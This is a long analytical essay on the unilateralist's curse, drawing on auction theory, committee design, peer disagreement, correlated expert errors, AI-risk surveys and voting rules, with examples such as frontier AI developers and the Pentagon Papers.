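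A would-be unilateralist has to find out or guess how many other people have already considered the same plan. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests asking how likely it is that others have had the idea, why they might not have had it, and, if they did, why nobody has visibly acted on it. If the idea is safe to mention, the would-be unilateralist can ask around. Otherwise, the plan itself gives some indication. If it would occur to any competent person in the field, several people have probably considered it without saying so, but if it depends on a recent and surprising result, there may have been none. People are likely to overestimate how original their ideas are, and should allow for that.

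### When nobody knows the number

Bidders in auctions often do not know how many rivals they have, a problem McAfee and McMillan (1987) studied in *Auctions with a stochastic number of bidders*. For goods with a private value, the best bid is a weighted average of the bids that would be best for each possible number of rivals (Lauermann and Speit 2019, *Common-Value Auctions With an Uncertain Number of Bidders*).

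Uncertainty about rivals affects real bidders. Kong (2019), in *Not Knowing the Competition*, studied sealed-bid auctions of oil and gas leases in New Mexico, where firms had their own reasons for valuing the same lease differently. Firms that turned out to be the only bidder had offered several times the minimum price, which they would not have done had they known they were alone. Kong attributes the high bids to uncertainty combined with risk aversion, with firms paying more to insure themselves against competitors that might not exist.

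The unilateralist's curse, though, resembles an auction for a good with a common value, where the simple average fails. In *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, Lauermann and Speit (2023) analyse a good whose value is either high or low. Each bidder has a private signal about the value, and the number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent random arrivals when only their average number is known. Winning suggests that any rivals had worse signals, which is bad news about the good, but it also suggests that there were few rivals, which makes the bad news milder.

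If bids rise with signals, the winner's curse is strongest for bids in the middle of the range. The lowest possible bid wins only when there are no rivals, and their absence is not evidence about the value of the good. The highest possible bid would win whatever signals the rivals had, so winning with it is uninformative too.

Lauermann and Speit illustrate the point with an unusual auction in which the price first falls and then rises, and anyone can stop the auction and buy. Bidders are willing to pay more late in the auction than in the middle, because if the good is still unsold by then, the likeliest explanation is that there are no other bidders, rather than that many rivals all think badly of it.

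The same inference applies to a finding that nobody has published. If the number of other people who considered it follows a Poisson distribution with average m, the odds that publication is good are

3 × e^(−m/2)

The 3 again comes from the researcher's own favourable impression. The rest is the ratio of the chance that none of the others had a favourable impression of a good paper, e^(−0.75m), to the same chance for a harmful one, e^(−0.25m). The next table compares the result with the result when the researcher knows the number exactly.

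| Others who considered the step | Chance it is good: exact number known | Chance it is good: only the average known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 52% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 2% |

Silence is weaker evidence against the step when the number is uncertain, because it is partly evidence that the number was small.

Greater uncertainty about how many others have had the idea has a larger effect. Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that nobody else has had the idea and that ten people have. The chance that publication is good is then 74%, whereas averaging the answers for the two known numbers would give about 38%. Ten people who were ready to publish would hardly ever all have stayed silent, so the silence makes it about 99% likely that nobody else has had the idea. If the ten would act on only some of their favourable impressions,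 the chance that publication is good drops a little further, but never below about 69%.

Situations with few other people able to act deserve extra weight, so it is also a mistake to average the thresholds for action. In the bell-curve model, the best threshold was 0 for a person alone and 1 for each member of a group of four. Someone who is equally likely to be in either position, and expects any others to reason the same way, should set the threshold at about 0.25, not at the average of 0.5. This is because a lone agent's choice always determines the outcome, while in a group of four someone else will often have acted already.

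This helps outsiders who cannot tell how many insiders have considered a question, but only if there is a serious chance that no one else has. Someone who is sure that between eight and twelve experts have considered a step gets almost no relief from not knowing the exact number. Anyone who thinks a harmful publication is much worse than a missed good one should still require stronger evidence.

The number of people who consider a step may also depend on how good it is. *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2022) studies auctions in which the unseen number of bidders varies with the true value of the good. A similar dependence can raise or lower the chance that the researcher's paper is good. If an average of five people would consider it whatever its value, silence leaves a 20% chance that it is good. If good ideas attract an average of six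 people and harmful ones four, the chance falls to 8%, because a good idea would have been less likely to escape notice. If the averages are reversed, the chance rises to 40%.

Some results from the auction models have no counterpart here. Lauermann and Speit find that bidders with different signals bunch on the same bids, and that the standard auction has no equilibrium when bidders expect enough rivals. Those results come from competition over price, and a unilateralist names no price, so only the lesson about inference carries over.

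### When any one person can block

So far, N has been the number of people who can make something happen. When a step needs everyone's consent, N has to include those who can stop it, and the most pessimistic of them decides. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. The United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues presume that some vetoes reflect national interests, and the curse does not apply to those. Others may reflect sincere disagreement about the common good.

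*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares letting either of two equally skilled reviewers approve a project with requiring both to approve it. If each reviewer approves a good project with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) under the first rule and p² under the second. The same formulas hold for a bad project, with a lower p. Reviewers who are right 75% of the time would let through 94% of good projects and 44% of bad ones if either could approve, but 56% of good projects and 6% of bad ones if both had to. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* calls the first rule a polyarchy and the second a hierarchy, and likewise finds that polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones.

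Most organisations can choose something in between. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) treats the design of a committee as partly a choice between these two kinds of error. Imagine a panel of ten people who decide on grants for AI safety research, each of whom judges a proposal correctly 90% of the time:

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Panel rejects a good proposal | Panel funds a bad proposal |
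|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost never | 65% |
| 2 | almost never | 26% |
| 6 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 26% | almost never |
| 10 | 65% | almost never |

If every panellist has a veto, the panel turns down about two good proposals in three, although its members are individually quite reliable. A panellist with doubts can correct for this as a would-be unilateralist can, by asking what it would mean if their vote were decisive. A veto matters only if all nine colleagues approve. Even if each panellist were right only 75% of the time, the odds that the proposal is good would be 3^8 to 1, or about 6,600 to 1, provided the other nine voted honestly on independent impressions. The lone objector should normally give way, unless the objection rests on something the others could not have known.

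Whether a refusal blocks a step depends on how one describes the step. The panel can stop its own grant, but it cannot stop the project if the applicant can go to another funder. The most pessimistic panellist then decides each panel's answer, and the most optimistic panel decides whether the project gets money. This combination can work well. Suppose there are ten funders, each with three panellists who must all agree and who are each right 90% of the time. Some funder will support a good project almost every time, and a bad one only 1% of the time. If any one panellist could approve a grant, some funder would support the bad project 96% of the time. This works only if the funders judge independently. If they all accept one funder's refusal as final, that funder's panel can veto any project, and more than a quarter of good projects will go unfunded.

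This symmetry between acting and blocking has led to an argument about censorship. People sometimes cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason to withhold a blog post or a finding, and sceptics suspect that the real motive can be to protect some group's power. The sceptics point out that an author who publishes over other people's objections acts unilaterally, but so does a review board member who suppresses a post that the other reviewers think is fine. They call this suppression a heckler's veto, a term that usually refers to silencing a speaker by shouting or taking loud offence. The curse is as much a reason to distrust the lone censor as the lone author.

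They also suggest that a forum where readers vote posts up or down may already offer enough protection. If one user wrongly decides that publishing someone's home address is a good idea, the majority will vote the post down, and other users will learn not to do the same. A post that most readers approve of might still be dangerous, but the cause would then be the majority's poor judgement and not the curse.

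The usual reply to the point about censors is that it is an objection to vetoes, not to advance review. Reviewers can vote, which removes the problem for them just as it does for authors. The principle of conformity also applies to blocking, so a lone censor who follows it would already hold back.

The case for relying on readers' votes is weaker. Readers vote after publication, and nobody can take back a home address once strangers have copied it. Readers may also fail to recognise a danger that is obvious to a few experts. Explaining the danger might spread the idea further, but if an expert objects without explaining, readers can't easily tell the expert from a heckler. Voting also won't stop a community that doesn't mind spreading harmful material, though that is a shared bias and not the unilateralist's curse.

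The sceptics are right that the argument also applies to people who call for caution. But somebody who can only complain about a post, or vote it down, cannot block it and should not be counted as having a veto. That changes if a field adopts the custom that nobody should publish when any colleague objects. If fifty colleagues each object whenever their own estimate of a publication's value is below zero, a publication worth +1 would go ahead less than once in five thousand times.

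## Whose judgement counts as evidence

A colleague's objection can be good evidence about whether to publish a finding, even if the colleague could neither publish it nor block it. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, the group able to do so included only people with high-level security clearance. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the peers whose opinions should have counted with him may have been a wider group. A soldier back from Vietnam, for example, could not have leaked the documents but might have had a good idea of whether the public needed to see them.

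People who cannot act give no evidence by holding back, so their judgement helps only if the agent can learn or guess it. How much it should count depends on what they want, how well they judge such questions, and whether they are likely to make the same mistakes as everyone else the agent has listened to.

### Shared aims

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists six conditions for the curse, which need to hold only approximately:

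- Several actors share the same goals.
- More than one of them can take the step whatever the others do.
- The step would make a significant difference to those goals.
- The actors judge the step independently, and none is reliable enough to be sure whether it is good.
- Each of them acts if, and only if, their own judgement is favourable.
- With enough actors, the step therefore happens too often.

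Shared goals make the actors' judgements evidence for one another. If ten organisations all want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems and nine refuse to start a campaign, each refusal is evidence that the campaign would not serve that goal, unless the organisation refused because a campaign would upset its donors. The essay also treats the curse as a special case of people imposing burdens on others who have not agreed to them, and warns that the remedies do not reliably work when goals differ.

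An outsider can therefore object that insiders' restraint is weak evidence about the common good. A company may keep a finding secret because publication would help its competitors, and a government may do so because it hopes to use the finding against a rival. The strength of this objection depends on how differently insiders would behave if publication were a good idea.

Suppose a researcher wants to publish a flaw in a widely used AI system, and asks an employee of the company that made it, a government official and an independent researcher. The figures here are invented:

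| Who objects | Chance of objecting if publication is harmful | Chance of objecting if it is good | Effect of an objection on the odds that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | 90% | 80% | × 1.1 |
| Official | 80% | 50% | × 1.6 |
| Independent researcher | 75% | 25% | × 3 |

About nine objections from employees would match one from an independent researcher, and it would take more if the employees had all heard the same arguments at work. But an employee's opinion is much stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest. An employee would support publication 20% of the time if publication were good and 10% of the time if it were harmful, so the employee's support doubles the odds that it is good. The figures may also overstate the independent researcher's reliability, since that researcher could want the flaw published because a colleague would get the credit,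 or want it kept secret because a rival would.

People with different aims can still supply facts. An official who cares mainly about national advantage may know that criminals are already exploiting the flaw, and this matters to the researcher whatever the official wants. The researcher will therefore often learn more by asking such people how many systems have the flaw, or how long a repair would take, than by asking whether to publish. Their answers might be biased, but the researcher may be able to check a factual claim.

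People's aims can differ even when nobody is selfish. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 4.3, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.2. A safety researcher and an engineer who disagree about a campaign for AI welfare may therefore agree about its effects but differ over how much those effects matter. In that case, the engineer's opposition is only weak evidence that the safety researcher has misjudged the effects.

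This reasoning is easy to take too far, because almost anyone can find some impure motive in their opponents. Sincerity is also hard to use as a test. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues discuss mafia bosses who might believe that their cartel serves the common good. Likewise, an employee may sincerely believe that the world will be safer if their company stays ahead. Such a person has the aim that the argument requires, but may share a bias with all their colleagues.

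### Epistemic peers

Philosophers have written a lot about how far other people's disagreement should change someone's view, and much of it concerns epistemic peers. King, in *Disagreement*, describes a peer as someone equally intelligent and equally well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also gives a looser definition, on which two people are peers about a question if they are equally likely to answer it correctly. Someone more likely to be right is an epistemic superior, and someone less likely is an inferior. Under the looser definition, two people can be peers even if one has better evidence and the other has greater ability or has spent more time on the question. The same person can be a superior on one question and an inferior on another.

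The standard example of peer disagreement is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Most people would say both should become much less confident. The equal weight view generalises this to say that a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own, and that any reason for discounting it has to be independent of the disagreement. An outsider who thinks the insiders are biased therefore needs evidence other than their opposition, such as the shares they own in the company. Insiders who call an outsider naive also need independent evidence.

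Steadfast views allow people to keep their opinions even when a peer disagrees. One argument for them is that some evidence is private. A person can describe an intuition or an experience to others but can't give them the intuition or experience itself. The usual reply is that the peer has private evidence too, so its existence alone favours neither side.

Secret findings are an exception, because one side really does have more evidence and both sides know it. A researcher who has read a dangerous result has a good reason to give less weight to the opinion of someone who has only heard that it exists. That reason is weaker if the outsider's objection doesn't depend on the details, such as when the outsider knows from long experience that a particular journal can't keep a manuscript confidential.

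Another position, the total evidence view, is that opinions never entirely replace the evidence they came from. Suppose the evidence supports a claim with a probability of 0.3, but two people misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they compromise on 0.8, the result looks reasonable to both, but the person who started at 0.7 is now further from 0.3. A researcher who polls twenty colleagues about a risky paper should still reread the paper.

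Exact peers are rare, and people who disagree usually don't know which of them is better placed to judge. According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible to treat such cases like disagreements between peers, because neither side has a positive reason to favour its own view. The philosopher Machuca similarly argues that people rarely know enough about their own standing, or their opponents', for trust in themselves to break the tie.

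### Competence

In the report's running example, a risky paper is equally likely to be good or harmful. An independent opinion from someone who is right 75% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of that opinion by 3. The multiplier is 9 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for someone who is right 60% of the time. One person at 90% therefore provides as much evidence as two people at 75%, or between five and six at 60%. The opinion of someone who is right half the time provides no evidence, and if people are usually wrong about a type of question, their agreement is evidence for the opposite view.

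Condorcet's jury theorem also depends on whether each voter is right more than half the time. It shows that the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and all have the same chance of being right, which must be above one half (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 15 is right 79% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 21% and 2%.

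The theorem's guarantee that larger groups do better also fails when competence varies. Three judges who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority verdict 97% of the time. Adding two judges who are right 60% of the time lowers this to 94%, because the weaker judges sometimes overturn a correct verdict. The drop comes from counting every vote equally. An agent who weighted each opinion properly would never let the two weaker judges overturn the majority of the three stronger ones, and would still be right 97% of the time. Adding a less competent person to the evidence group therefore does no harm as long as the agent doesn't overrate them.

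Competence depends on the type of question as well as on the person. The encyclopedia's example is a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Judges who are right about most trials may be wrong about most trials of this kind. AI researchers could likewise be wrong more often than right about findings that look harmless to anyone without training in biology. Consulting more of them would then make everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

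Insiders often know the facts that most directly affect the value of an action. People at an AI company may know how well an attack works, whether a fix is coming, and which other companies have discovered the same attack. But outsiders may know more about what happens after publication. A bank's security staff may know better how quickly criminals take up new methods, and a former legislative aide may be able to predict how politicians would respond to an alarming report.

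Field's survey shows a similar division of knowledge within AI. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers knew such ideas better but were less familiar with some of the harder concepts in ordinary machine learning, so neither group is better informed on every question. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which Field takes as a sign that lack of knowledge affects how people assess the risk. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

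An official who must choose between disagreeing experts has a harder problem. The encyclopedia's entry on disagreement describes five things a novice can check: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Track records would usually be the best of these, but they are limited for the most important questions about AI, since nobody has a long record of correctly predicting catastrophes that happen at most once. Agreement among experts is easier to observe, but it can mislead if they didn't form their views independently.

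*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that less reliable actors will take harmful steps more often than reliable ones. Suppose that one of the essay's ten organisations is right only 60% of the time, and the other nine are still right 90% of the time. The chance that somebody takes a harmful step rises from 65% to 77%. When exactly one organisation takes such a step, it is the unreliable one in 40% of cases, four times its share of the group. Someone who finds that they alone favour a step should therefore become less confident in their own reliability as well as in the step. But acting alone is not always a sign of unreliability, because an unreliable organisation that erred only on the side of caution would never act on a harmful plan.

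### Correlated errors

When judges tend to make the same mistakes, a simple formula shows how many independent judges they are worth. Suppose that n judges each estimate the value of a step. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the judges' average is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

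The first term in the brackets comes from the n separate errors. The second comes from the n(n − 1) ways to pair one judge's error with another's, each of which contributes a covariance of ρσ². The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. The two averages are equally precise when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of judges. It approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so a group with a correlation of 0.3 is never equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent judges.

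| Number of judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

Suppose there are 100 insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 10 outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.05. These values are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the correlations for AI safety. The insiders count as about 3.3 independent judges and the outsiders as about 6.9. If the insiders value a step at −0.5 on average and the outsiders value it at +0.5, the simple average of all 110 opinions is −0.41. Weighting each group by its effective number of independent judges gives +0.18, which changes the verdict from against the step to in favour of it.

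That calculation assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that insiders' errors are unrelated to outsiders' errors. If the insiders' typical error were about 30% smaller, the two groups would deserve equal weight. The outsiders' advantage also depends on a very low correlation among their own errors. If that correlation were 0.2, which might be more realistic for ten people who read the same news, the ten would be worth only 3.6 independent judges.

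The formula concerns correlated errors, not correlated opinions. A hundred people may agree because they are all right, in which case they share no error. Forming opinions in private also doesn't guarantee that people's errors are independent. According to the encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but doesn't remove the influences they share, such as common evidence, concepts or training. If the shared evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, even an infinitely large group of otherwise excellent judges will be wrong about one time in ten.

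A commenter in an online discussion of the curse gives an extreme example. Suppose 90% of a population belong to one religion and take their opinion from the same guru. The other 10% follow many different religions and gurus, and all think this guru is wrong. By a simple headcount, an action the guru supports would be the will of the majority, and anyone who opposed it would be a unilateralist. But in a population of 100, the 90 followers supply one independent judgement between them, and the other ten people may supply ten. If the guru and each of the ten are right 75% of the time, the odds that the guru is wrong are almost 20,000 to 1.

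The guru could know something nobody else does, and the minority might have a common source of their own, such as a dislike of the dominant religion. Real experts also rarely copy a leader completely. The example is still a useful warning against judging a view by how many people hold it in a field where many of them learned the subject from a few prominent writers.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide tend to be "remarkably low". Panels of AI models that grade other models' answers illustrate this, because researchers can check their judgements against an answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 language questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent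 to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an expected figure of fewer than one for independent judges. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if the judges had been independent.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 AI judges, which were equivalent to about 2.6 effective judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli's human annotators scored better on the same measure, at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective judges. Still, two researchers from the same laboratory probably tend to share more mistakes than two from different laboratories.

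Correlation has a second effect, which works in the insiders' favour. When people's errors move together, the most optimistic person is closer to the rest, so a lone optimist is less likely to appear. In the bell-curve model, at least one of 100 naive agents with independent errors would take a step worth −2 in 90% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 55%, the same as for about 35 independent agents. But the judgements of those 100 people provide only as much evidence as 3.3 independent judgements. The group of people who could act and the group whose judgement counts as evidence therefore need different discounts for correlation, even if they have the same members.

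The remaining danger is that everyone is too optimistic at once. If the 100 insiders averaged their estimates, they would wrongly favour a step worth −1 in 3.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the ten outsiders. A vote among the insiders would not prevent these mistakes, because most of them would make the same error.

Discussion can raise or lower the value of a consensus. When people share their evidence, each person's judgement improves, but their remaining errors become more alike. The improvement usually outweighs this drawback if they exchange facts and arguments, but not if they merely learn which opinion is popular. If people follow the principle of conformity by holding back from action but still think for themselves, their judgements remain useful evidence to others. If they adjust their opinions to fit in, the consensus appears stronger but is weaker evidence.

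### How expert views on AI risk cluster

Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster tended to see AI as a tool that its users can control, to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and to believe that people can always switch off an AI system that behaves badly. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and gave safety research a higher priority. Safety researchers were more likely to hold the second set of views, as their average answers on the five-point scale suggest:

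| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Human-surpassing AI is too far away to worry about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

When groups give such different answers to a factual question, at least one group must be making a mistake that many of its members share. The survey can't show which one. It is also weak evidence about safety researchers as a whole. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about 9% of the respondents worked on safety. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had attended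 the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they could be even more alike than safety researchers in general. The survey also predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, which has probably changed some of these answers.

Forecasts of AI progress cluster less by profession. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presents the first results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks the same people for predictions. Individual experts disagreed widely, but the institute saw no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Experts also differed little from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, although the experts expected somewhat more progress where the two groups disagreed.

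These results are compatible with Field's. People can agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether the result will be dangerous, and none of the institute's professional categories separates out safety researchers. If an action's value depends mainly on the pace of progress, a computer scientist may gain little independence by asking an economist instead of another computer scientist. Asking someone outside one's own cluster seems much more important when the value depends on whether people could control an advanced system.

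However, even if professions don't differ in their judgements, their errors may not be independent, because all of them could be making the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date at which AI researchers expected human-level AI moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in one from 2023. Many people changed their minds in the same direction, perhaps because they had seen the same evidence. The review leaves open whether they were learning from it or continuing an old habit of placing such AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, which would be a shared error that lasted for decades. It also notes that question wording and the choice of respondents affect such surveys' results.

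The panel's experts expected much faster progress than the general public did, but significantly slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did. The leaders may know about systems that nobody outside has seen, or they may have talked themselves into believing forecasts that attract investors. Either would lead to the same disagreement, so an outsider can't judge from the disagreement alone how much weight the leaders deserve. Their past forecasts would be a better guide, since some of the predicted dates have now passed.

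Outsiders sometimes correct experts' work. After the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results, a forum user called titotal talked to the institute about an error in how one survey question was framed, and published a full explanation. The institute revised both its report and its forum post.

A researcher with a risky finding can usually consult only a few people, so it matters who they are. If the researcher has already asked three insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, a fourth such insider would add the equivalent of 0.23 independent judges, while an equally competent outsider with unrelated errors would add one. The outsider would be a slightly better choice even if their typical error were twice as large, provided the researcher could trust them to keep the finding secret.

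## Who should have a vote: the able, the competent or the affected

Asking outsiders for their opinion does not give them a say in the decision. A researcher could learn a great deal from a bank's security staff and still think that only the people able to publish the finding should decide whether to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues start from that position. Two of the rules they suggest for following the principle of conformity use a majority vote, and in both the voters are the people able to act.

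### The two voting rules

If the people able to take a step can communicate, each should press for a majority vote among them, accept the result, and encourage the others to accept it. If they can't communicate, perhaps because they don't know who the others are, each should imagine the vote and take the step if and only if they judge that a majority of those able to take it would approve.

A real vote does well in the paper's model because the median estimate decides the outcome, and one very optimistic person cannot move the median much. When five agents consider a step worth −1 in the earlier bell-curve example, at least one wrongly favours it 58% of the time, but a majority does so only 3% of the time. A majority also wrongly rejects a step worth +1 only 3% of the time.

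An imagined vote depends on how well people guess what the others think. If all five guess correctly, the outcome is the same as in a real vote. If each assumes the others agree with them, the rule changes nothing and the figure goes back to 58%. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even when the guesses are poor, as long as the most optimistic people realise that they are unusually optimistic.

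Taken literally, the imagined-vote rule requires a scientist who thinks publication would be harmful to publish anyway if most colleagues would approve. In practice this hardly matters, because one of those colleagues can publish instead. It matters more when a step needs everyone's consent, because a lone objector then has to agree to something they believe is a mistake, or the most pessimistic person will decide for everybody.

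### Reasons to widen the vote

People who cannot take a step may still be good judges of it. The 2016 version of the paper, unlike the 2013 version, mentions the possibility of giving a vote to everyone whose ability to evaluate the step passes some threshold. Adding these voters could greatly reduce errors. In the earlier example of the risky paper, a majority vote was wrong 16% of the time with three voters but less than 2% of the time with fifteen.

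If only competent people can vote, somebody has to decide who counts as competent. A test of machine learning knowledge would admit different people from a test of biological weapons knowledge, and someone who already has a view on the proposed action can probably guess which test would admit more people who agree. A strict test might also exclude some of the people able to act, who would then have less reason to respect the result.

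Another argument for a wider vote is moral. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could take a step, two of whom think it would be best to do so. The step would affect millions of other people, almost all of whom think it would do more harm than good. A vote among the three would approve the step by two to one, but a vote among everyone affected would overwhelmingly reject it. In the 2013 version, they wrote that preferring the smaller vote "might seem odd". In 2016 they went slightly further and wrote that the larger vote might seem morally preferable.

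The example combines two reasons for listening to the millions. Their opposition is evidence that the step is a bad idea, especially if they know things about their own lives that the three agents do not. They would also bear the consequences, which might entitle them to a say even if they were poor judges. This second reason is harder to turn into a voting rule, because a majority vote ignores how much each person stands to lose, so a thousand people who would each save a few pounds could outvote a hundred who might die.

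Bostrom and colleagues' remaining argument concerns people who could have become able to take the step but decided not to. Someone who thinks a technology is too dangerous to use may never develop it. A vote among the able excludes that person but includes everyone who liked the idea enough to prepare for it. The 2016 version calls this a problem for the vote's accuracy as well as its fairness.

### A vote among frontier AI developers

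Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. If they voted on whether to build a more powerful kind of system, the result could depend on who was left out of the vote.

Suppose twenty companies have the money and staff to become frontier developers, and each has a 75% chance of judging correctly whether building frontier systems would be good for the world. If building them is harmful, about five companies will go ahead and fifteen will stay out. The five would vote unanimously in favour of building, but all twenty together would vote against it by about 15 to 5.

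If building the systems is good, about fifteen companies go ahead, and they too vote unanimously in favour. The developers' vote is therefore the same whether the systems are good or harmful, so it gives no evidence either way. The number of companies that entered the field is much better evidence, but only to someone who knows how many considered entering.

This is the extreme case, in which nobody changes their mind. If the five developers set aside their first impressions and voted on new, equally reliable evidence, a majority would wrongly approve a harmful system only about 10% of the time. Real developers presumably fall in between. They learn a lot from building AI systems, but they have also hired people who believe in the work and promised investors that it will continue.

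The argument has less force where companies stayed out for other reasons. Most organisations that cannot build a frontier system lack the money, chips or expertise, and never had to decide whether building one would be wise. Leaving them out does not bias the vote in the same way. A developer that entered the field because it expected others to build the systems regardless could also vote for a halt that applied to everyone, even though it would not stop alone.

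Adding academic researchers might not restore the missing opposition either. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about systems that could take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. University researchers were more sceptical than those at frontier companies that this would lead to explosive growth. Some academics may therefore be outside the companies because they doubt the technology will be so powerful, and they might see little reason to restrict it.

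One way to reduce the bias would be to give a vote to everyone who had the resources to enter the field five years ago, whether or not they did. That would include investors who refused to fund a developer and researchers who turned down jobs because they thought the work was dangerous. But people's accounts of why they stayed out would be hard to check, and anyone who now dislikes AI would have an incentive to say they had once considered building it.

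### Reasons to narrow the vote

Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for excluding some of those who could act. Suppose each of five nations could carry out a project to cool the planet. Four agree to hold a vote and follow the result. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the others decide.

Each nation that agrees to accept the majority's decision gives up some of its freedom to decide for itself. It seems unfair for the fifth nation to influence what the other four do if it will not give up the same freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to the majority's decision, since only those that did could vote.

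The fifth nation's vote can considerably change the chance of approval. If it votes in favour, the project needs only two of the other four nations. If it has no vote, the project needs three of the four, assuming a tie means no. For a project worth −1 in the bell-curve model, the chance of approval is 12% in the first case and 1.4% in the second.

Excluding the fifth nation doesn't stop it, though. If it can cool the planet alone and is determined to, the project will happen after either vote. The argument is therefore strongest when the committed members can pressure whoever stays outside, or when the reluctant party cares enough about having a vote to change its position. In a vote on AI development, excluding a company that refused to be bound would be fair to the others, but they might then doubt that their own restraint was worthwhile.

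The only reason Bostrom and colleagues give for keeping to the able group is that its members would often be relatively easy to identify. This is true of the five permanent members of the Security Council, but much less true of the people who might find a particular flaw in an AI model.

It helps if the voters are easy to identify, especially when the vote is imagined, because a person who can choose the voters after forming an opinion can usually find a group that agrees. Who is able to take the step is at least partly a question of fact, so people who disagree about the step might still agree on who could take it. There is more room for argument about who is competent or affected. But a group that is easy to identify can still be the wrong group, and Bostrom and colleagues' example of a whistleblower shows why.

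### The Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg leaked papers that revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. According to Bostrom and colleagues, most people with clearance to read the papers presumably did not think that giving them to the press would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have had to conclude that he should not leak them.

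A broader electorate could have reached the opposite verdict. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of 100 cleared officials would have supported the leak, along with 60% of the public:

| Voting group | For the leak | Against the leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 officials | 10 | 90 | Forbidden |
| 100 officials and 400 members of the public | 250 | 250 | Tie |
| 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public | 610 | 490 | Permitted |

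If millions of citizens voted too, the officials' votes would hardly affect the result unless the rules gave them extra weight. This is a drawback if the officials know something important, for example that the papers would expose an informant.

As with the vaccine scientists' discovery, the public could not have judged the papers without reading them. The note in the 2013 version that raises this difficulty also suggests a way around it when the vote is imagined. Ellsberg could have imagined a public that knew what was in the papers, and asked whether a majority would want them released in the real world, where the public did not know. The question has to be about the real world because people who already knew the contents would gain nothing from a leak in their own.

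This method is sensible, but it relies on the would-be leaker to imagine the public fairly. Someone already convinced that the truth will outrage people is likely to imagine an outraged public. Ellsberg could have partly tested his guess by looking at how people had reacted to earlier revelations about the war.

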